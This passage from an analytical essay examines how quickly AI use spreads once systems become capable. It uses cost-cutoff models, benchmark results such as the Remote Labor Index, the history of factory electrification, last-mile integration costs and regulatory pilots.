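| Mid-2023 | about 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| March 2026 | about 500,000 |

By March 2026 it was operating in ten American cities. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

The cars had been improving throughout the pilot years, but gradual improvement was worth little to the business while each car still needed a safety driver. A taxi with a safety driver has all the labour costs of an ordinary one, plus expensive sensors and computers. The company saves money only when the car is safe enough to drive with nobody at the wheel, so a car that needs human help once a day is worth far less than one that almost never does. A chatbot can be useful when it is much less reliable, because the user can usually ignore a bad answer.

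Self-driving taxis have probably taken off where people can order one, but they are still a tiny part of the market. Uber handles roughly 270 million trips and deliveries a week worldwide, over 500 times Waymo's figure for March 2026. To reach new customers, Waymo has to buy cars, test them on local streets and satisfy local regulators; it can't just put its software online. So most people who don't use self-driving taxis have none available to them, much as Alabama's farmers in the 1930s had no hybrid corn worth buying.

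## As AI improves, will its use at work jump or climb steadily?

At work, somebody usually has to notice and correct a bad answer. How good AI must be before people use it for a task therefore depends heavily on how much trouble its mistakes cause, which varies a lot between tasks.

### When is an AI attempt worth making?

Suppose a task costs w to do by hand. An AI attempt costs a, checking the result costs r, and the AI succeeds with probability s. If the checker always spots a failure and a person then does the task by hand, the expected cost is

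a + r + (1 − s) × w

Compared with doing the task by hand from the start, AI saves

s × w − a − r

This is positive only if s is greater than (a + r)/w. If w is $100, a is $5 and r is $25, AI saves money only when it succeeds more than 30% of the time. At 20% it loses $10 a task, at 60% it saves $30, and at 90% it saves $60.

In this example, the cost of checking affects the cutoff much more than the price of AI does. Halving the price of an attempt lowers the cutoff from 30% to 27.5%, while halving the cost of checking lowers it to 17.5%. If checking a task costs as much as doing it, using AI never saves money, however cheap the AI is.

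When AI's success rate on a task passes the cutoff, using AI for that task goes from a small loss to a small gain. Total use therefore jumps only if many tasks have similar cutoffs, as in the threshold model for prices. Suppose AI's success rate rises by 10 percentage points a year on every task. If the cutoffs are spread evenly from 10% to 90%, an eighth of tasks become worth giving to AI each year. If nearly all the cutoffs lie between 80% and 90%, few tasks become worth giving to AI until the success rate reaches 80%, which could take years, and nearly all the rest do over the following year.

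At a much higher success rate, checking the AI's work stops being worthwhile. Suppose an unnoticed mistake costs $1,000. Skipping the check saves $25 per task but adds $900 to the cost of each failure, so skipping makes sense once fewer than about 2.8% of tasks fail. As the AI's success rate rises from 90% to 97.2%, the cost per task falls from $40 to about $33. As the rate rises from 97.2% to 100%, the cost falls from $33 to $5. Self-driving taxis are an extreme case, with safety drivers serving as the check.

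### Long tasks

Many tasks are a series of steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If a task has 20 steps and AI succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^20. The savings below use the same costs as before.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Saving on a $100 task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | −$18 |
| 95% | 36% | $6 |
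| 99% | 82% | $52 |
| 99.9% | 98% | $68 |

AI reaches the 30% cutoff for the whole task when it succeeds at about 94% of steps. In this example, improving from 90% to 99% per step takes AI from losing money to halving the cost of the work, although the same improvement looks modest on a test of single steps.

The calculation assumes that AI never notices its own mistakes. An AI that corrects bad steps can finish long tasks even if its steps are fairly unreliable, and its success rate then rises less steeply as the steps become more reliable.

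### Handing over several steps at once

A firm doesn't have to check every step. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that can let AI run through several steps in a row, with a person checking only the last one. If the AI keeps trying until the whole chain works, the expected checking time is

time to check the last step / (q1 × q2 × ... × qn)

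where each q is the AI's chance of success at one step. Adding a step to the chain lowers the chance of success but needs no extra check. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better, because interrupting the chain would cost more.

The order of the steps in a job also affects how much time AI saves. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes a person five hours by hand. Managing an AI takes one hour per attempt, whether it attempts one step or a chain of them. The AI always succeeds at five of the steps and succeeds at the other five only one time in ten. If easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest way to do the job takes 30 hours, with the AI doing each easy step separately and the person doing the hard ones. If the easy steps all come first, the AI can do them in a single one-hour attempt, and the job takes 26 hours.

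Another of the paper's examples shows how better AI can trigger a reorganisation. To make a product, a highly paid specialist does a short step that is hard for AI, and then a lower-paid worker does a long step that is easy for AI. The AI's quality is a number q from 0 to 1, and its chance of success is q on the easy step and q⁶ on the hard one.

| AI quality | Cheapest arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
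| Below 0.25 | two people, no AI | 18 |
| 0.25 to 0.77 | specialist by hand, AI helps with the long step | falls from 18 to about 12.5 |
| Above 0.77 | AI does both steps, one lower-paid worker checks the result | falls from about 12.5 to 2 |

The old and new arrangements cost the same at 0.77, so the cost doesn't jump there. But the specialist's job disappears all at once, and further improvements in AI become far more valuable. Improving from 0.76 to 0.77 cuts the cost by about 0.03, and improving from 0.77 to 0.78 cuts it by about 1.1.

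This result depends on who can do the checking. At a quality of 0.77, the chain works only about one time in six, so the lower-paid worker has to reject about five bad outputs for every good one, including those with mistakes in the specialist's step. If checking required someone as skilled as the specialist, the switch would come at about 0.88, and the cost would never fall below 5.

Demirer and colleagues also looked for chains in real data. They combined a US government list of job tasks with records of which tasks people give to Anthropic's AI, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. Tasks that people give to AI tend to be next to each other in that order. Similar tasks are also more likely to go to AI in occupations where the neighbouring tasks do. Both findings fit the theory, but they rely on the language model's guess at the order of tasks, and they cover a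 single period, so they cannot show whether firms reorganise suddenly.

### The range of uses

Workers can often start using AI without waiting for their employer to reorganise anything. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, model a worker who splits the day between doing tasks and supervising an AI that produces a fixed mix of them, such as a lot of drafting and a little analysis. Using the AI is worthwhile if

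χ × cos φ > ϱ

Here χ is how much the AI produces per hour of supervision, and ϱ is the value of an hour of the worker's own effort. The angle φ measures how far the AI's mix of tasks is from the mix that would help the worker most.

When χ is only just above ϱ, the worker uses an AI only if its mix is almost perfect. As χ rises, the largest acceptable angle grows quickly at first. It is 8 degrees when χ is 1% above ϱ, 16 degrees at 4% and 60 degrees at 100%. Koren and colleagues suggest this could help explain rapid adoption when a tool goes from not quite good enough to just good enough.

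The angle probably makes the growth in uses look more sudden than it is. With only two kinds of task, the share of possible mixes that are worth using grows in proportion to the angle, so it rises quickly at first. With three kinds, the share no longer has that early surge, and with more than three, it grows slowly at first and then faster. Real jobs involve many kinds of task, so a sudden expansion is likely only if the available AI tools cluster around what workers need most. That is possible, since developers try to build tools people want.

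The model also separates whether someone uses AI from how much they use it. A worker who has just passed the entry point spends almost no time using AI, and that time grows gradually as the AI improves. If the AI can't produce something the job requires, the worker never hands over the whole job. The number of users can therefore jump while hours of use climb slowly. Survey results fit this pattern somewhat, since far more employees use AI at work than use it daily.

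### Evidence for a steady climb

The main evidence against jumps comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues' *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They took 6,648 tasks from the US government's list, all at least partly text-based, and used a language model to help write realistic examples of each. Five of 41 AI models answered each example, and people who had worked in the relevant occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

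The study collected 60,845 ratings. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success across all the models ranged from 50% on legal tasks to 69% on the written side of installation and repair work.

Mertens and colleagues distinguish "crashing waves" from "rising tides" by how success depends on the length of the task:

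log-odds of success = α + β × log10(time the task takes a person)

If β is strongly negative, AI nearly always succeeds at short tasks and nearly always fails at long ones, with only a narrow range of lengths in between. A small improvement shifts that range toward longer tasks, and AI quickly goes from failing to succeeding at the tasks the range passes over. If β is close to zero, an improvement raises success a little on tasks of every length.

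Mertens and colleagues estimate β at −0.27, which means that if AI succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length, it succeeds at about 53% of tasks ten times as long. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found a much steeper decline on software and research tasks. Using METR's 2025 data, Mertens and colleagues get a β of −1.08, which would cut the success rate from 60% to about 34%. Newer models raised success rates by similar amounts on short and long tasks.

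The difference from METR's results seems to be real. Dropping METR's shortest tasks hardly changes its slope. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would make the slope based on their estimates look too flat, but their typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the gap. A more likely reason is the kind of work, since one subtle bug may make a whole program fail, while a memo may still be good enough with one weak paragraph.

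The study has several limits:

- Each prompt contained all the information the AI needed. At work, someone has to find that information first.
- Answers could be no longer than 700 words, and the AI could not open files, use software or ask questions.
- The newest model came out in August 2025.
- The ratings measure what AI can do, not how much people use it.

A smooth average can also hide sudden changes in individual tasks. If each of 1,000 tasks went overnight from impossible for AI to easy, on a random date within ten years, the average success rate would rise by a steady 10 points a year, although every worker would experience a jump. Such jumps would be hard to detect in the study, because it has at most two examples of each task and tried only five models on each example. Its main comparison is between short and long tasks, so it can rule out a wave of jumps that moves from short tasks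 to long ones, but not separate jumps scattered across tasks of any length.

### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 complete projects in areas such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, and counts partial success as failure. Most of the projects were paid work that freelancers had already done. The average project took a professional 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. Reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the AI succeeds only if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

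In October 2025 the best AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions by itself) succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had risen to 15.8% by mid-2026, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November the best score reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%.

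In log-odds, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is about nine times as fast as the one Mertens and colleagues measured. Some of it came from giving the AI more resources. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project, while later ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The later agents also had 24 hours, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised drafts until they improved. But bigger budgets alone can't easily explain the jump from 17.9% to 41.3% between two successive models.

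All-or-nothing scoring explains part of the speed. If a project had 20 parts that all had to be right, raising success on each part from 83% to 96% would be enough to raise success on the whole project from 2.5% to 41.3%. A small improvement could have fixed some early failures. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 18% of failed projects had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files, and 36% were incomplete. Still, in this example failures on each part fell by about three quarters in a year, while Mertens and colleagues found that failures on text tasks took over two years to halve. The parts must have improved quickly too, unless projects typically have far more than 20 of them.

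Evidence on project length also counts against the 20-part picture. If longer projects had more parts, AI should fail at them more often, but the Center for AI Safety found that success was flat or slightly higher on longer projects. AI still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, while it finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

Mertens and colleagues call a flat relationship between task length and success a rising tide. By their definition, the Remote Labor Index also shows a rising tide, even though success went from almost nothing to two fifths in about a year. Their measure describes which tasks improve together, not how fast they improve.

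METR's newer results also show rapid change. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They have risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

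Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. With the slope of −1.08 from METR's older data, that would raise the success rate on a task from 34% to 60% in a year, about three times the pace Mertens and colleagues found. The comparison is rough, because the slope may have changed and METR's latest tasks have answers that are easy to check. But AI has clearly been improving at very different speeds on software, text tasks and freelance projects.

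### From success rates to use

The cutoff formula shows roughly what the freelance scores mean for clients. The average project is priced at $633. If the AI uses its full $150 budget and checking its work costs a tenth of the project's price, using it saves money if it succeeds more than about 34% of the time. Fable 5's success rate was well below that, while Fable 5.2's would be above it on the same budget. For a $200 project with the same AI budget, the cutoff would be 85%. These cutoffs are probably too high, since many projects don't use the whole budget.

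Clients also know what kind of work they need, so few of them face the average success rate. Even the weak agents of 2025 did relatively well at sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. Clients can therefore start using AI for a few kinds of work long before the average project passes its cutoff, which makes the overall rise more gradual.

Checking AI's work is likely to stay expensive for a while. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human reviewers with an AI judge, but the judge accepted 18% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6%. In one of these projects, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom. It produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A client would have to open the 3D file to notice, which takes the right software and some skill.

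So far, surveys show use climbing steadily. The share of American firms using AI rose from 17% to 25% in roughly the year that the best freelance score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. But a survey that counts the firms using AI could miss a jump in how much work each firm gives it. Fable 5.2 also came out after the latest of these figures.

### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a reason to expect a jump in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by around 2027, AI would go from being a chatbot to something more like a colleague, a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company like a new employee, use its software, message its staff and work alone on long projects. Earlier AI systems would take a lot of work to fit into each company. If that work took longer than inventing the drop-in worker, companies would still be making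 little use of the earlier systems when the drop-in worker arrived, and the economic value of AI would rise abruptly.

The reasoning is easy to add to the cutoff formula. If fitting AI to a workplace costs K and the firm does the task n times, AI pays only if

n × (s × w − a − r) > K

At the costs given at the start of this section, AI that succeeds 60% of the time saves $30 a task. If K is $60,000, the firm must do the task more than 2,000 times to recover that cost. Raising the success rate to 90% lowers the threshold to 1,000, and also cutting K to $1,200 lowers it to 20. A firm does very few tasks thousands of times in the same way, but it does a great many at least 20 times. An AI that needed hardly any fitting could become worthwhile for many of those tasks at once.

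*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when automating a task has a fixed cost, such as training a model, AI's advantage over people depends on how much of the task there is to do. *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* (Krass) reports an estimate that automation with computer vision, which often needs such training, would be worthwhile for less than 4% of American labour costs.

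Firms also have a reason to wait. If a company expects next year's AI to need much less fitting, spending $60,000 this year may be a waste, just as buying a machine can be when its price is falling fast. Firms that expect a drop-in worker could therefore make less use of the systems that come before it.

Events since 2024 have partly supported Aschenbrenner. He expected companies to be slow to build the earlier systems into their operations, and most large companies outside the technology industry still haven't done so. But workers started using chatbots without waiting for their employers, since they could copy text in and out by hand. Some of the use that might have come in a jump has therefore already happened.

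The Remote Labor Index also gives some support to the idea that one general system can replace a lot of customization for particular jobs. The Center for AI Safety ran the models in standard coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, adding little except the ability to see the screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. The models attempted architecture, music and video work with this same set-up, so nobody had to build a separate AI for each trade.

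But a freelance project is much easier to hand over than a job. Each project Mazeika and colleagues used came with a written brief and all the necessary files, and they left out work that required talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on such tests would not mean AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. A new employee has to find out what the boss wants, which files are out of date and whom to ask.

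Anthropic's figures suggest that operating a computer is no longer the main obstacle. Fable 5.2 scored 89% on a test of computer use but only 51% on a test of business workflows. An AI can operate the software correctly without knowing how a particular company handles an unusual invoice.

A drop-in remote worker would also be limited to work that people can do remotely. The research institute Epoch AI used a language model to classify the tasks in American occupations and found that about 34% could be done from home. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. In most jobs, then, even a perfect remote worker could take over only some of the tasks, and the employer would have to find someone else for the rest or redesign the job. Epoch AI still concluded that automating all remote work would probably at least double the American economy, so a jump confined to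 remote tasks could be very large.

The biggest gap in the argument is that AI would still need its work checked even if it could be dropped into a workplace without costly adaptation. If a drop-in worker succeeded at 41% of projects, somebody would have to find the 59% that failed. Managers check new employees less as they learn what each person can be trusted with. They could do the same with AI, except that a new model may fail at different things from the old one.

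If Aschenbrenner is right about what is holding AI back, the evidence should appear first in small firms. They repeat each task fewer times, so they gain the most from avoiding the fixed cost K. Large American firms are now about twice as likely to use AI as very small ones, and AI that can act as a drop-in remote worker should narrow that gap quickly.

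## How long after AI can do a job will it be widely used for that job?

The first electric motors in American factories could replace steam engines without any other changes inside the building. But the big gains from electricity came only in the 1920s, about 40 years after a factory first used a motor, once many firms had reorganised their factories around electricity. People who expect AI to spread slowly often cite this case.

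### Factory electrification

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories powered their machines in the 1880s. A factory usually had a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that meant carrying half-finished goods back and forth. Every shaft turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft stopped a whole room.

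Electric motors took over this job in three steps. At first, one motor replaced the steam engine and turned the same shafts. In some textile mills, a single motor drove more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s, some factories began to use several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. In the last step, called unit drive, factories gave every machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts.

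Until factories gave each machine its own electric motor, electricity saved them little money. Power made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, and using one motor to drive a group of machines typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal. At best, that lowered total costs by about 0.75%.

Unit drive was worth far more, because owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. Without heavy shafts hanging from the roof, buildings could be lighter and cranes could travel overhead. By 1901, manufacturers were reporting 20% to 30% more output from the same space, machines and workers, although those with good results were probably the most eager to report them. But unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, and a firm had to rearrange or replace its factory to get the full benefit.

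The table shows electric motors' share of the power capacity that drove factory machinery. The 1919 figure is from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), and the rest are from Devine.

| Year | Electric share |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

From 1909 to 1929, this gives a k of about 0.12 a year. Computers spread among American workers at about the same rate from 1984 to 1993, and generative AI has recently spread more than twice as fast.

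Paul David, the economist who had earlier studied the reaper, made the case famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's main explanation for the slow spread of electricity, that replacing "still serviceable manufacturing plants" was unprofitable. David added that it took time to build up a group of architects and engineers who knew how to design an electric factory.

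An example shows why waiting could be sensible. Suppose an old factory spends $100 on labour, materials and power for each unit it makes. A new electric factory would spend $80, plus $25 in interest and depreciation, for a total of $105. The owner of the old factory should keep it, because running it is $5 a unit cheaper. A new firm has to pay for a building either way, which would bring the old design to roughly $125 a unit, so the electric one is much cheaper. New firms can therefore adopt electric designs at once, while established firms wait for their buildings to wear out.

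The eventual gains were large. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. Electricity explains only part of this growth, because industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, relative to other prices, which gave firms another reason to reorganise. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth.

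### Did factories have to wait so long?

More detailed data suggest that the delay was much shorter near hydroelectric plants. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries that used a lot of power with industries that used little, both near the plants and farther away. By 1900, productivity in the power-intensive industries was already growing faster within 70 kilometres of a plant. These industries also changed their machinery and their mix of workers within about ten years of electricity's arrival. When the researchers compared industries without considering location, they found the familiar long lag.

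In Damron's records of individual factories in North Carolina, the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Steam-powered mills were more likely to switch than water-powered ones, probably because the water-powered mills had more money invested in their old equipment. Corporations switched more often than partnerships or sole owners, who may have found it harder to raise the money. Being near a hydroelectric plant made a mill more likely to switch only within about 30 kilometres.

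*Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, a study of urban transit, printing and paper making, puts more weight on engineering. It found that adoption lagged for a long time where electric motors were technically hard to apply, but was generally rapid once someone had a workable solution.

So a factory with cheap power, money to invest and a motor that suited its machines could benefit within a decade. The 40-year figure partly reflects how long those conditions took to reach most factories. This makes electrification weaker evidence for a long delay with AI, because most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need. It is still good evidence that a technology can be in use for years before firms reorganise around it.

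### The productivity J-curve

Even when firms reorganise, the benefits may not appear in economic statistics for a while. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that new technologies need a lot of investment that national accounts mostly miss, such as redesigning work and training people.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a week, and their firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten workers have produced a better way of working, but it isn't counted as output. The next year, all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units a week. Measured productivity is now 15% above its starting level, which overstates the improvement, because part of the extra output is the return on the uncounted investment. On a chart, productivity dips and then rises, roughly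 like a letter J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above its official level if uncounted investment related to computer hardware and software were included.

The dip in productivity can also be real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, and found that firms using industrial AI lost productivity at first. They held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, all signs of a costly change in production. Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average, but a manager deciding whether to adopt AI doesn't know whether the firm will be one of them.

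The J-curve makes disappointing results hard to interpret. Krass reports that eight in ten senior executives say AI has had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm. These firms could be at the bottom of a J-curve, or AI could be of little use to them. Knowing how much they spend on redesign and training would help to separate these explanations, since the J-curve can't explain the lack of effect at a firm that isn't reorganising anything.

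### The argument that AI will take decades

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, citing electrification as one example. They think invention, products and diffusion each have separate limits.

Invention means new methods and the abilities they give AI. Researchers often measure these abilities with exams and benchmarks, which are a poor guide to whether AI is useful in practice. Some knowledge comes only from slow or expensive real-world trials, such as experiments on people.

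Poor reliability holds back AI products. The essay's example is a tool from the medical records company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed.

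Diffusion depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay divide it into early adoption and adaptation. In the slides' programming example, a language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Adaptation would mean that software is tailored to each person.

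This division fits the evidence so far fairly well. Nearly half of American workers started using generative AI within four years, but few organisations outside the technology industry have reorganised their work around it. Fast early adoption is therefore weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is mostly about adaptation.

Their conclusion still depends on AI resembling earlier technologies in the relevant ways. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. People had to reorganise factories to suit electric motors. If AI can do some of the reorganising for its own adoption, the speed at which people did this in the 1910s is a poor guide to how quickly firms will adapt to AI.

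### The last mile

Last-mile cost is the cost of fitting a working technology to a particular workplace or task. The best estimates of it are for computer vision, AI that interprets images.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a small bakery as an example. Checking ingredients takes up about 6% of a baker's work, so in a bakery with five bakers on $48,000 a year each, a camera system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year. But the study puts the engineering cost of a typical system at $1,765,000 to build and about $243,000 a year to maintain. At the study's 5% discount rate, a bakery would need about 220 bakers to break even over five years, before paying for training data and computing. With a bare-bones system, which costs $165,000 to build and about $123,000 a year to maintain, it would still need about 55.

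Svanberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to 414 visual tasks across the American economy. *The last mile problem in AI*, published by Brookings and written by some of the same researchers, says that 80% of vision tasks were technically feasible to automate. Tasks that were both feasible and worth the cost of automating accounted for only 23% of the pay workers receive for vision tasks. The bare-bones system would raise that share to 49%. The researchers also found that each equal increase in the share worth automating requires costs to fall by the same percentage again.

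A later MIT estimate, which Krass reported as under 4%, sounds like a collapse from 23%. The two numbers are percentages of different things. The later study, by Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, gives both kinds:

| Estimate | Share of pay for vision tasks | Share of all American pay |
|---|---|---|
| Svanberg and colleagues, each firm has its own system | 23% | 0.4% |
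| Li and colleagues, each firm has its own system | 10.8% | under 4% |
| Li and colleagues, firms in an industry group share one | 96.7% | under 4% |
| Li and colleagues, the whole economy shares one | 99.6% | under 4% |

The figure to compare with 23% is therefore 10.8%. The under-4% figure stays low even when AI takes over nearly all visual tasks, because those tasks are such a small part of American work.

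The drop from 23% to 10.8% is harder to explain. The later study, unlike the earlier one, assumes firms can automate part of a task. That option should not by itself make AI worthwhile for fewer tasks, so the lower figure presumably comes from different estimates of costs and of how complicated the tasks are.

The jump from 10.8% to 96.7% matters most for forecasting, and it comes entirely from firms sharing the cost of development. A general language model is already shared, so it avoids much of the expense that kept the bakery from using computer vision. But each firm still has to pay to connect the model to its own records and teach it the firm's rules.

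### Reasons to expect a shorter delay

Unlike electrifying a factory, using AI for office work rarely requires a firm to scrap expensive equipment. In the factory example, the firm delayed the switch because its old building was paid for and still worked. A firm can start or cancel an AI subscription in a month, and a better model can replace the old one overnight.

This advantage is smaller for physical work, where somebody has to build and install machines. Computing capacity could also run short. If demand for running AI rose tenfold and the supply of chips grew by 50% a year, supply would take almost six years to catch up. In the meantime prices would rise, and the least valuable uses would have to wait. Models that need less computing per task would end the shortage sooner.

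AI may also do part of its own integration. An AI that can write software can connect itself to a company's databases, and it can read years of old invoices to learn how the company handles exceptions. If integration takes a team two years and AI can do half the work, the team might finish in one.

AI can't easily take responsibility for its mistakes. Suppose an AI makes a harmful mistake once in 10,000 decisions, and each mistake costs $500,000. The expected damage is $50 a decision, and somebody has to pay for it. If the developer refuses liability in its contract, the customer has to cover the damage or buy insurance, and an insurer with no past claims to study may charge far more than $50 a decision. An AI that is as accurate as a person could still be too expensive to use.

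New firms can avoid some of these problems by starting with AI. They have no old procedures to replace, just as a new factory had no line shafts. In MIT Sloan's description of her study, McElheran says that adopting AI causes friction "particularly for established firms". But new firms need customers, and in fields such as law and medicine they need licences. If AI-based firms took 5% of older firms' remaining business each year, they would need about 13 years to win half the market. Competition would probably push the older firms to change sooner.

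The most ambitious argument for a short delay is that partial automation speeds up further automation. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Tom Davidson, 2023) models how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means that the AI would take less than a year to set up and would be profitable to use. Davidson's best guess was about three years, partly because AI would do more and more of the research that improves AI.

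In the simplest version of the feedback, if AI does half of a research team's work at negligible cost, the same people can do twice as much in total. If it does 90%, they can do ten times as much. This assumes that people can always move to the work that remains and that nothing else holds them up. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, doubling the speed of the human work shortens the project by only a quarter, and even instant human work would just halve it.

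Davidson's three-year figure also refers to what AI could do, not how widely people use it. Faster research brings forward the date when AI is good enough and may reduce the cost and effort of integration, but it does much less to speed up decisions by courts or medical regulators.

### Legal delays

A pilot in Utah shows how the law can slow the adoption of AI by requiring supervision that is eased in stages. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that an AI from Nolla Health could begin prescribing acne treatments without a doctor's visit, which the company says is a first for the United States. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and after that a doctor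 checks a weekly sample.

These stages need not take long. At 20 patients a day, the service would reach its 500th patient in 25 days. The longer delays are likely to come before and after the pilot. Utah had to agree to the pilot before it could start. Afterward, good results with acne creams would not show that AI can safely start someone on a blood thinner, and other states make their own rules about who can prescribe. But Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, so permission for one use may make the next easier to get.

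The pilot is also a case of partial automation. While a doctor approves every prescription, the AI saves the patient a visit, but most of the saving in doctors' labour comes only when the rules allow them to check just a sample.

### Use inside AI companies

An AI developer can use a new system before anyone else can buy it. The developer already has staff who know how the system works, and it needs no sales contract and usually no licence. If the work is AI research, the developer's own engineers can check the results.

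General Electric made electric motors, and the first large installation of group drive was probably in its own plant at Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors turned about a mile of shafts. According to Devine, the company's salesmen undoubtedly made good use of the experience. Electric motors did little to help General Electric's engineers invent better motors, but AI that does AI research could help produce its successor. Under Davidson's argument, this may be its most important early use.

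Public sales could therefore lag behind the most important use, which is the developer's own. A forecaster who watched only sales might think a product was unused while its developer relied on it every day. Developers have reasons not to wait too long to sell, since they need revenue to pay for chips and their rivals may sell first.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI companies track how much of their own research AI is doing, in a standard format that they could share. They consider this the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in ability. They also suggest that anyone who expects slow progress should reconsider if AI starts doing more than half of AI research. Outsiders can't apply that test unless the companies publish their figures.

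### What experts expect

Experts forecasting AI often confuse what it will be able to do with what people will use it for. In a survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues, who discuss the survey, describe the later date as also requiring economic deployment. On that description, the 69-year gap would look like a forecast of the delay in adoption.

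That reading is probably wrong, because both questions told the researchers to "think feasibility, not adoption" and both were about machines doing work better and more cheaply than people. The main difference was that one asked about tasks and the other about occupations, so most of the 69 years seems to come from how people respond to the wording. The answers are also unstable. Compared with the previous survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of occupations moved 48 years earlier. The survey is from 2023, which is old for a survey about AI.

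More recent forecasts suggest that AI will improve quickly but that its use will grow more gradually. Krass reports an MIT projection that by 2029, AI will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 80% to 95% of the time. In late 2025, the median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. These forecasts are compatible because AI can be good enough for many tasks long before firms change how they work.

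### A worked forecast

A forecast is easier to check if it concerns one job and separates the causes of delay:

date of wide use = date of adequate performance + time to acceptable cost + time for integration + time for approval

The ranges below are for two jobs. One is making routine changes to a company's existing software, with a person approving only the finished result. The other is writing first prescriptions for common illnesses, with no doctor approving each one. "Wide use" means AI does half of this work in the United States. The ranges are in years from the end of 2026, and they are illustrations, not estimates from data.

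| | Software changes | First prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate performance | 0–2 | 0–4 |
| Acceptable cost | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Integration | 1–4 | 2–6 |
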